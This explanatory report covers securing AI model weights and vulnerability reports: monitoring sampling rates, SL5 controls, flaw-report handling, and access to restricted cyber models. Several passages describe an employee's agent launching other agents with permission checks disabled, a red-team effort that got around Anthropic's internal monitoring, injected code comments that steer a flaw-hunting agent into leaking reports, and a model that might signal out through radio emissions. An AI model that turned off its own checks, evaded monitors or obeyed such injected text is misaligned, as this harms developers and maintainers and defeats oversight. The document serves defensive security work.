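Monitoring of how staff and internal programs use the models is patchier. One of Anthropic's automated monitors reviews 25% of the significant actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If it picks requests at random at the 0.2% rate, it has an 18% chance of reviewing at least one of 100 requests that misuse a model, and an 86% chance if there are 1,000. It would therefore probably review some part of a long search for flaws but none of a short one, and it might not recognise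 the misuse in the requests it did review.

Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect because it keeps adding computers at different providers, whose security varies, and because it thinks attackers will gain from better models faster than defenders do. It also says that when a developer blocks fake accounts and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

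### What developers have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on protection against state hackers.

| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
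|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Probably about SL4 |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Probably about SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

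None of the policy's thresholds concerns hacking, so a model's ability to find and exploit thousands of zero-days doesn't trigger any security level. Yet attackers would want that model's weights more than almost anything else a developer holds. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, but that decision restricted who could use the model and didn't require the company to guard the weights any better.

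Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The argument has some force when applied to theft. Suppose three developers have equally good models and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 27%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 20%, but if all three do so, it falls to 3%.

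The argument fails when one developer is well ahead, because a thief who wants the best model can then steal it from only one place. For this situation, the policy commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it lapses once the company believes it has lost its lead.

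Most of Anthropic's plans for better security are goals rather than firm commitments. The company will publicly grade its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had launched what it calls "moonshot" projects, which look for ways to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers, though launching this research is a much easier goal to meet than stopping those attackers.

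Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. In 2024, RAND researchers found no concrete security plans in such frameworks, which is partly why they wrote their own detailed lists.

All of these promises are voluntary and separate from developers' legal duties. Anthropic uses other documents to address the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53, which sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used that chapter as the main basis for a sample framework that any developer can copy. Neuberger's remark about what companies should be "required" to do suggests she doesn't think the existing rules are strict enough.

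### How an outsider could check a rating

Companies rarely have a reason to invent security weaknesses, so it is useful when one admits to a weakness, as Anthropic does. If a company says its security is strong, someone else needs to check, and different kinds of checks reveal different things.

| Type of check | What the reviewer learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment from outside | What the company has published and what people who know it will say | Secret controls, and gaps that nobody has noticed |
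| Review of an unredacted report | Whether the company's reasoning holds up | Whether the controls work as described |
| Audit of procedures | Whether the company followed its own policy | Whether the policy is any good |
| Simulated attack | How real systems and staff respond | Attacks that the testers can't carry out |

Anthropic's policy provides for an audit of procedures about once a year. It requires outside experts to review a risk report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticism. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, can ask for a review at any time. thezvi noted that the Trust had not asked for one for the August report and thought it should for the next report.

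Outside review can show that a developer's claims about risk are poorly supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined part of the February report, with access to material that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models automating research was very low, and METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review didn't cover security, but an outside reviewer could examine the claims about the security of model weights in the same way.

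Simulated attacks come closest to testing what a rating is meant to predict. One METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get around the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. RAND's SL3 calls for well-funded tests by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and also acts as an insider. At SL4, testers try to steal the weights.

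A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove much less. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *s* that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the solution of

(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.05

If testers fail to break in ten times in a row, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that upper bound to 3% would take about 100 straight failures, and no company is likely to pay for 100 elaborate break-in attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like the testers. Testers who lack a state's zero-days or its ability to place a spy on the staff can't show that a company has reached SL4.

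Checking a developer's safeguards also creates new secrets to guard. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public risk report to keep them out of search engines and training data. But its policy requires it to show the full version to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns if the public version is misleading. An insider planning a theft could use the full version to find gaps in the monitoring.

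## How can developers protect weights and flaw reports?

Developers can make model weights hard to steal by keeping few copies and limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. Flaw reports are too small for a data limit to protect, and outsiders need to read them, so developers can instead minimize the number of reports exposed in each break-in. The strongest protection for weights needs buildings and chips that take years to produce, but a developer could probably introduce most of the measures for flaw reports within months.

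### Fewer copies and narrower access

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so he will look for the least protected one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's report on weights, lists extra, less secure copies among the ways around a company's main defences. Thiergart (2025), who heads a project on protecting AI models from states, said in the talk *Security* that developers sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops as recently as May 2025.

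Deleting spare copies of the weights costs little money, but it makes researchers' work less convenient, and customers far from the remaining servers wait longer for answers. The measure fails if the developer forgets a copy, which might be in a backup or among the *checkpoints*, the versions of a model saved during training.

Most employees who use a model never need to open its files. They can send requests to a program that runs the model and returns only the answer. Someone who steals an ordinary employee's password can then use the model but can't copy it, unless a flaw in the program gives them access to the files. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need more freedom, and Nevo suggests giving them isolated computers for the most flexible kinds of access. Working on isolated computers slows their research.

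### A limit on outgoing data

Hardware can cap how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Unlike an alarm, a cap works even if nobody notices the thief. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, make a cap the last line of defence for weights. They leave the number open because it depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants to hold out. If the weights take up *M*, a thief can compress them to a fraction *c* of that size, and the theft should take at least *T* days, the daily limit is

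*M* × *c* / *T*

Suppose the model takes up one terabyte and a thief can compress it about sevenfold, as in the earlier example. To make the theft take five years, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 79 megabytes a day. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 20 million tokens, enough to give 10,000 people 2,000 tokens each. That limit would be workable for a company's own researchers but too low for a product with millions of users.

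Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use less of the allowance. The developer can remove the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or send out only an experiment plan and have a weaker model outside carry it out.

A cap on network traffic has to cover all copies of the model combined. If a developer keeps copies at five sites, each with the same limit, a thief with access to all five could take a different fifth from each and finish in one year instead of five. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

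### Encryption while the model runs

Encrypting weights on a disk protects them from someone who steals the disk. But a chip can only calculate with decrypted weights, and the computer that controls the chip, called the *host*, can normally read the chip's memory. An intruder who takes over the host can therefore copy the weights.

*Confidential computing* is meant to stop the host computer from reading the weights. The weights reach the AI chip in encrypted form, and the chip blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the results before restoring that access. Traffic between chips is also encrypted, so tapping a cable in the data centre reveals nothing useful.

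Before the chip receives any weights, it has to prove that it is genuine and running approved software, a process called *attestation*. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it started with and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint won't match the approved one, and the developer's system won't send the weights.

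RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* treats secure processing of this kind as a basic measure for AI systems, but current chips provide only part of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for some of the protection, and that chip makers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. An intruder might also leak data by combining several approved operations. In one research design, the chip checks that operations run in an approved order. Developers could instead bundle operations into larger programs and test each bundle for leaks, which takes more work but doesn't depend on the chip maker.

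The people who would have to pay for such hardware seem to want it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

### Isolation

The SL5 draft puts all work on the most dangerous models on an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection, so an intruder on the internet can't reach it directly. Smaller areas inside that network, called *weight enclaves*, hold the weights and run only approved code. AI models can write and run experiments in the rest of the network, on machines with few privileges, so that a carelessly written or malicious program doesn't run next to the weights.

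Each enclave has to fit in one building. The outer network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but every line between sites has to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The second device wouldn't help if both used the same encryption method and someone had secretly broken it. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that any long-distance line can withstand attacks by the strongest states.

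Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft therefore requires the enclaves to have shielded cabinets that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding would also guard against a more speculative danger, that an advanced model might deliberately vary the signals to communicate with someone outside.

An isolated network still has to take in training data and code, either of which may contain material designed to manipulate a model. The draft calls for holding everything from outside in a separate area until software has screened it, with people checking what the software flags, but says today's screening isn't good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

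### Two-person approval and staff vetting

Two-person approval is meant to stop a single dishonest employee, like Peter Williams at Trenchant. Under the SL5 draft, two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one must have the highest internal clearance. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither half works alone.

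Suppose 100 employees can reach the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 63%, but the chance for at least two is 26%, and those two would also have to find each other. If software picks the second approver at random, a thief has about a 1% chance of getting an accomplice, and may otherwise alert an honest colleague.

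Approval takes time, especially at night, and busy people may agree to requests without reading them. Approval can also fail when the requester is senior. Williams was a general manager, and a subordinate might not have asked why he needed a file.

Vetting is meant to keep such people away from the weights. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two tiers also require interviews with the applicant and people who know them. Staff in the third tier must report foreign contacts. Those in the top tier accept restrictions on their work after they leave, and the company rescreens them every 13 months.

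A private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, because it can use only the records that the law lets it see. It also can't obtain government clearances for them on its own. According to RAND, a US agency has to sponsor each applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. Thiergart called the clearance process too slow for the AI industry and said many critical technical staff are not US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that developers manage foreign employees' access under *technology control plans* instead of excluding them, as firms that handle other export-controlled technology do. Privacy laws may also limit how closely a developer can monitor staff in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

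Even good vetting can miss people. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and had presumably passed its checks.

### What the SL5 standard covers first

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, published the draft a year later. Contributors included the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, though contributors did not necessarily endorse the whole document. The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, staff and supply chains. Most of the controls come from a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST, and the Task Force added instructions for AI developers.

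The Task Force started with buildings, hardware and staff because a developer can't obtain them quickly in an emergency. Builders have to fit the radio shielding, windowless walls and double-door entrances during construction. Chip makers have to add security features before they finalise a design. To vet staff properly, a company needs investigators, legal advice and a way to keep checking people after it hires them.

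The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. One of its main intended uses is to protect a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, because foreign states would have strong reasons to steal that developer's models. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

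Meeting all 43 controls in the draft wouldn't bring a developer to SL5, because the draft leaves out most ordinary security measures. The Task Force plans to add these later from existing government standards. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the Task Force is unsure how much assurance that gives.

The draft doesn't mention flaw reports as something to protect. A developer could treat them as outputs of a protected model, but the data cap works only if the protected files are much larger than all the data that has to be sent out. The cap wouldn't protect flaw reports, which are small and meant to be sent out.

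### Would isolation slow research too much?

Researchers in a weight enclave can't run code as they write it, because each program must first pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature. If this approval took a day, someone who now makes ten small changes a day, each depending on the last, could make only one. Training a model across several sites might become impossible, since large amounts of data would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives.

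Thiergart accepted part of this objection in 2025. She said that the strict compartments typical of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that engineers wouldn't move to the desert to be near a data centre. The draft's outer network and remote offices are meant to reduce these problems.

The Task Force's main reply is that developers should build the ability to switch to Security Level 5 (SL5) now, but use it only when they need it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as being able to switch within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo makes the same argument and adds that developing the tools doesn't by itself slow AI research.

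A switch that takes three to six months may be too slow for a developer that has just discovered how dangerous its model is. In the earlier example, a thief leaking one gigabyte a day could steal a compressed model in 144 days, before a six-month switch was complete. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide to switch while the model was still in training, when it knew less about what the model could do. Nevo suggests reducing the delay with small secure sites that could take in such a model in an emergency.

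Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the US government should own them. He doubts that companies would pay enough, because others would suffer most of the harm from a theft and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind its rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology admits that, on the current path, SL5 will probably come too late for the first models that automate AI research.

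An air-gapped model can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this will matter less as developers get more of a model's value from using it in their own research. This argument is less convincing for a model like Mythos Preview, which helps defenders mainly by letting outside companies search their own code. A developer could keep its newest model isolated for some months and then move it to ordinary servers, but defenders would have to wait, and the weights would lose the protection of the air gap while they were still worth stealing.

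Nobody has published measurements of how much SL5 would slow real research, so both sides are guessing. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers. These could show whether the slowdown is closer to 5% or 50%.

### A procedure for flaw reports

A developer can protect flaw reports in six steps:

1. Store the report and the exploit separately.
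2. Open each case only to the people working on it.
3. Encrypt each case with its own key.
4. Record who reads what.
5. Delete the exploit and the search logs once a fix is out.
6. Publish a hash of the report.

Anthropic documents its hashes in detail, and OpenAI restricts who can read its mailing list for reports. The other steps mostly apply lessons from the thefts at Mozilla, HackerOne and the CIA, so how well they would work at an AI developer is a matter of judgement.

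Developers can keep exploits separate from flaw reports, so that someone who breaks into a mailbox gets a description of the flaw but no working attack. The people who check a flaw usually need only a file that triggers it. A full exploit, which takes control of a machine, mainly shows how serious the flaw is, and the developer can keep it offline or decide not to build one. A thief with a capable model could still write an exploit from a good description, so this step does little more than delay an attack.

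Developers can limit what an intruder can read with a stolen password by giving employees access only to the cases they work on. If an employee works on 30 cases, an intruder with that employee's account can read 30 reports instead of all 4,458 in Anthropic's November backlog. A search program could check for duplicates, which Anthropic has found in large numbers, and return only a matching case number, so the employee doing this job wouldn't need access to every report. Administrators are harder to restrict because they run the system that controls access.

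Encrypting each case with a separate key helps protect against administrators and stolen backups, since a copy of the database is unreadable without the keys. The service that issues the keys can also limit access by number of cases instead of bytes. If it gave each person at most 20 keys a day, a thief using one account with access to every case would need 223 days to read the backlog. Developers should encrypt the severity ratings too, so that the thief can't use them to find the worst flaws first.

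HackerOne found its dishonest employee through its logs. Logs need to be kept where the store's administrators can't change them. They should also trigger an alarm when someone reads unusually many cases or cases not assigned to them, so that the company doesn't have to wait for a customer to complain. Logs are less useful against an employee who steals only the cases assigned to him, perhaps by photographing the screen.

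Exploits remain dangerous after a fix comes out because many people are slow to install it, as happened with WannaCry. The model's search logs can be more dangerous still, since they may describe other suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Before deleting the logs, the developer should open a separate case for each promising lead and test that the fix works. Deletion makes it harder to investigate mistakes later, and it is incomplete if copies remain in backups or at an outside firm.

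### How Anthropic uses hashes

A hash lets a developer prove that it knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes for many of the unfixed flaws. Its ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November.

Anthropic records each finding in a fixed-format file, then computes a hash of the file with the standard method SHA-3-512. Changing a single character in the file would produce a completely different hash. Guessing the contents from the hash is impractical because a guesser would have to match long passages of text exactly.

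The file contains only a separate hash of the proof of concept, not the proof of concept itself. Anthropic can therefore store the two apart, or publish the report alone, and still prove later that they belong together.

After sending the report to the maintainers, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery to the public ledger. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and publishes the original file for most findings, so anyone can compute its hash and compare.

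The date beside a hash is weaker evidence than the hash itself, because it comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. A sceptic would need an old copy of the ledger to be sure when Anthropic made the commitment.

Hashes remove one reason to show people the details early, but they don't prevent theft. They could even help a thief sell a stolen file, because a buyer could compute its hash, find that hash on the ledger, and confirm that the file is genuine and the flaw still secret.

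### Inkwell's flaw under this procedure

The table uses the invented flaw in Inkwell, the free program that turns scanned pages into PDF files, as an example. It compares a thief who copies the developer's database without the keys to one who takes over the account of someone working on the case.

| Days | What happens | What the database thief gets | What the account thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
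| 0 to 14 | The model finds the flaw, and an outside firm checks it | Unreadable text | The report and the test file |
| 14 to 61 | The volunteers work on a fix | Unreadable text | The report, but the test file only if the person still needs it |
| 61 to 68 | The fix is public, but users don't have it yet | Unreadable text, though the fix reveals the flaw | A clearer explanation than the fix gives |
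| 68 to 98 | Users can update, and the developer deletes any exploit and the search logs | Nothing he couldn't learn from the fix | The report, which saves him some work |
| After 98 | The developer publishes the details | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The account thief can steal the most during the first 61 days, and the procedure can't prevent this because somebody has to be able to read the report. But he would get only Inkwell's flaw and perhaps 29 others, while an intruder in a store without these restrictions would get thousands.

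From day 14 the volunteers also have a copy of the flaw report, and the developer can't control how they store it. The developer can send them an expiring link instead of an attachment, so that a thief who breaks into their mailbox a month later can't open the report. The hospital stays vulnerable until it updates on day 150, whatever the developer does with its own files.

### AI agents with staff credentials

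An AI agent that works with an employee's password can read everything the employee can, and much faster. If the agent opens files it shouldn't, the logs may show only that the employee opened them. Anthropic had this kind of problem when an employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

A developer can give each agent its own identity, access to one case at a time, and a password that expires when the task ends. The agent shouldn't be able to grant permissions to other agents or switch off the checks on it. These restrictions make the agent somewhat less convenient to use, since it has to stop and ask when it needs another file. They fail if people get tired of the requests and approve all of them.

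Agents that look for flaws can be hijacked through the code they read, because strangers wrote it. An attacker could hide instructions in a comment in Inkwell's code, telling the agent to copy other companies' flaw reports to an outside address. Screening can't reliably catch such instructions. It is safer to assume that an agent reading outside code may obey it, and to block the agent's access to every other case so that it can leak only Inkwell's report.

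In Gekker and colleagues' survey, detailed permissions for agents ranked third in importance. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, but independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The SL5 draft counts misaligned models as an insider threat but leaves specific measures against them for later versions, so developers can't yet rely on it for those measures.

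### When someone steals the store

A developer should decide in advance what it will do if someone steals its flaw reports. The experts in the same survey ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third for value relative to cost. Such a plan might have helped the CIA when its hacking tools leaked.

In the first hours, the developer closes the thief's account, replaces the keys and copies the logs to a machine he can't reach. Staff should talk over phones or accounts outside the company's network, in case he is reading their messages. The developer can then use the logs to see which cases he opened. Cases he took only in encrypted form can wait, as long as the keys are safe.

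| Whom to warn | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the products whose flaws he read | The full report, a suggested fix and the news of the theft | The same day |
| Outside firms and partners with copies | How he got in, so that they can check their own systems | The same day |
| Coordination centres and agencies such as CISA | The makers who haven't replied, and the products at risk | Within days, after the makers |
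| Hospitals, banks and others who run the products | Temporary protections and the signs of an attack | When there is something they can do |
| The public | The affected products and where to get the fix | When a fix is out or attacks begin |

The most urgent warnings go to makers who don't yet know about the flaws in their products. In November, makers may have been unaware of up to 4,147 of Anthropic's confirmed findings.

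Confidentiality agreements shouldn't delay these warnings. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic has already loosened its agreements with partners. Future agreements could state whom each side may warn after a theft, so lawyers don't have to negotiate it that day.

The developer then has to choose which fixes to help with first. It can rank flaws by multiplying the number of vulnerable computers by the chance that the thief uses the flaw and by the number of days that help would save. This is better than ranking by severity alone, because some makers would fix their flaws quickly without help.

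| Product | Vulnerable computers | Chance that the thief uses the flaw | Days saved by helping | Expected computer-days avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular browser | 40 million | 10% | 2 | 8 million |
| A mail server run by volunteers | 500,000 | 40% | 60 | 12 million |
| Inkwell | 200,000 | 10% | 47 | 0.9 million |

The mail server comes first because the browser's maker can fix the flaw and distribute an update almost as fast without help, even though the browser runs on 80 times as many computers. A developer might still move Inkwell up the list, since an attack on a hospital can do more harm than an attack on an ordinary office.

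A hurried fix can break the product or miss part of the flaw, and publishing the fix shows other attackers where to look. If the logs show that the thief never opened a case, the maker is usually better off keeping to its normal schedule.

A developer without reliable logs has to treat the whole store as stolen. Anthropic's business customers used one of its models to patch about 100 flaws a day, mostly in their own code. Even if volunteers could match that pace, they would need about six weeks to clear the November backlog. If logs showed that the thief had opened 30 cases, volunteers working at that pace could patch those flaws in less than a day.

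## How can restricted models be shared safely?

Developers can share a restricted model more safely if they give each outside user access only to what their task requires and quickly notice when someone else is using that user's account. Anthropic and OpenAI take some of these precautions, but their strictest published rules cover only some users. Both companies also analyse customers' requests to catch misuse, and those requests can reveal the unfixed flaws that sharing the model is meant to help repair.

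### Who gets in

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. In April 2026, it named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements first, but the announcement did not list them, so outsiders can't compare them with OpenAI's.

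Later Mythos models have gone to a wider range of users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to approved partners, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Everyone else can use the Fable models, which have filters against dangerous requests.

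Individuals, companies and governments can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak's Blue tier, but only businesses can apply for Red. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security skills, the work they plan to do and the accounts they will use. It also considers how much an applicant could improve security for others. Buying OpenAI's products doesn't guarantee approval.

Approval lifts different safeguards on different models.

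| Model | Blue tier | Red tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Same refusals as the public, except for Blue users inside a Red organisation | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Same refusals as the public | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

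Blue users therefore get nothing extra from OpenAI's newest models unless their organisation also has Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their own customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a separate partner programme lets security companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into products and services. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* explains that these companies' customers get the service, while access to the model itself stays with the approved company. A few accounts can therefore help many organisations, but this makes those accounts more tempting to steal. A thief who used one to ask about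 hundreds of companies' systems might also look like an ordinary employee of a security firm.

Individuals can lose Daybreak access if they turn off the required account protection or no longer have an approved hardware key. They must then verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI has also removed some Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not say on its help page whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

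### Which controls would have stopped the Mythos contractors?

The press reported that the two-week Mythos Preview incident involved a borrowed login and a guessed address. Anthropic reported that what was probably the same incident involved an API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform. Some controls would have worked in only one of these versions.

**Limits by task** would almost certainly have stopped the contractors. Anthropic said they used models unrelated to their assigned work, so a server that checked each request against the worker's assignment would have refused their requests, even if they knew the right address. The check would have to apply to each worker, because the platform itself may have needed a key that worked for several models. OpenAI lets a customer's administrators turn Daybreak on for particular people and projects. Daybreak is off by default,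 but a thief using an account that already has permission could switch it on.

**Hardware-bound login** might have helped. The user has to plug in or tap a physical key containing a secret that nobody can copy, so a stolen password isn't enough. This could have kept out members of the Discord group who had only the contractor's password. It would not have stopped the contractor from logging in for them, or anyone from using a stolen API key, which works without a login.

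OpenAI's published rule on hardware keys also has gaps. It covers individual users, who generally can't get Red access, while organisations go through a separate process. Individuals must register a physical key but can keep other *passkeys* for signing in. These are secrets that a phone or password manager may store, and a thief who stole one might not need the physical key.

Restricting access to **approved networks** makes a stolen API key useless outside them. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on the customer's approved list. This would have stopped the Mythos contractors if they used the key at home, but not if they sent requests through the vendor's own system. An approved list is also hard to maintain if a vendor's staff work from many places.

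Named users, meaning one account per person, would mostly have helped Anthropic find the culprit. People can still share accounts when a rule forbids it. If an API key belongs to a program instead of a person, the program also has to record who made each request.

**Monitoring for unusual use** could have revealed the intrusion on the first day if it had flagged workers using models outside their assignments. That would have cut the exposure by more than 90%. An alarm for dangerous requests would probably have missed the intrusion, because the group reportedly kept to harmless ones. A developer that knows everyone's assignments could block requests outside them, so this kind of monitoring is most useful when its records of assignments are incomplete.

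**Applying the same rules to contractors' systems** would have helped only if it led someone to find the flaw in the data collection platform. That depends on the kind of flaw and how closely anyone had inspected the platform. A rule requiring vendors to report break-ins promptly would not have helped if the vendor hadn't noticed this one either.

### RUSI's study of outside testers

Outside organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour sometimes need deeper access than customers do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks of such access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study with support from Google. It drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including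 staff from AI developers, testers and security specialists. Workshop members and other experts reviewed drafts.

The study uses three levels of access. A tester with *black-box* access can only ask the model questions and read its answers. *Grey-box* access also lets the tester see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or train it further. With *white-box* access, the tester can see everything, including the weights and training data.

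The study's *Access–Risk Matrix* rates how much each type of access would help with each type of attack. High means the access is a main way to carry out the attack, medium means it clearly helps, and low means it helps only a little or indirectly. This table shows five of the eight types of access and five of the eight risks, with a dash where the study gives no rating.

| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Stolen logins or keys | Access that continues too long |
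|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Its internals, to read | High | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| Its internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Connected tools and API keys | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| The computers that run it | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, because a tester could remove safeguards or hide a backdoor for later use. They found that even black-box access has risks, since someone could train another model on the answers, which is called distillation.

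Oddly, the matrix gives no rating for stolen credentials in the row that covers API keys, although another table in the study lists them as a risk there. Anthropic says its contractors obtained a key of this kind. The ratings measure how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is. The study presents them as indicative, for others to improve as evidence from real testing accumulates.

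The evidence is still thin. Hurel and colleagues illustrate access that continues too long with a contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to the public, but this is an example of accidental exposure. Their example of Meta's LLaMA is more useful. In 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

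The study makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, such as hardware keys, limited permissions and passwords that expire automatically. Developers and testers share responsibility for most other measures, including reporting breaches and closing accounts when a test ends. The study also recommends checking a tester's own security before granting access. Automatic expiry protects a developer that forgets to close an account. However, it might have done little in the Mythos case if the contractors could have used the platform's flaw to get a new key whenever the old one expired.

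### Flaws in the monitoring logs

A developer can miss an attack if it checks each request separately. In an example from OpenAI, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question might be innocent, but together they could be preparation for a break-in. An automated system needs a record of past conversations to connect such requests.

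Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and their successors, for at least 30 days. Forrester notes that this overrode earlier agreements not to keep customers' data. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that criminals have used stolen customer logins, which are hard to spot without monitoring. Automated systems review the stored requests by default, and Anthropic keeps a record whenever a person reads them.

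These logs could be a better target than Anthropic's own list of flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, or about 1,100 a day. If they kept finding flaws at that rate with models covered by the 30-day rule, the logs would hold traces of more than 30,000 flaws at any time, about seven times as many as Anthropic's November backlog of open-source reports. Partners may already have fixed many of them, and a thief would have to search long conversations to find the rest, but could use a model to do it.

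Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that check for misuse without letting their own staff read the requests. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the request logs in its own cloud storage and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns across the stored requests and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The customer gets the full warning, while OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the misuse and can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

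OpenAI's design is safer when the threat comes from the customer's own security staff. If Anthropic sends a warning only to the customer, it could reach the employee whose requests caused it. Something similar happened at Trenchant, which put Peter Williams in charge of the person investigating his thefts. Even a limited signal to the developer would let it notice that a customer had received ten serious warnings and done nothing.

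If customers store the logs, an intruder at the developer can no longer copy all of them in one break-in. But some customers may protect their logs less well than the developer would. The automated checker also has to read requests unencrypted, so an intruder who took it over might be able to read them too.

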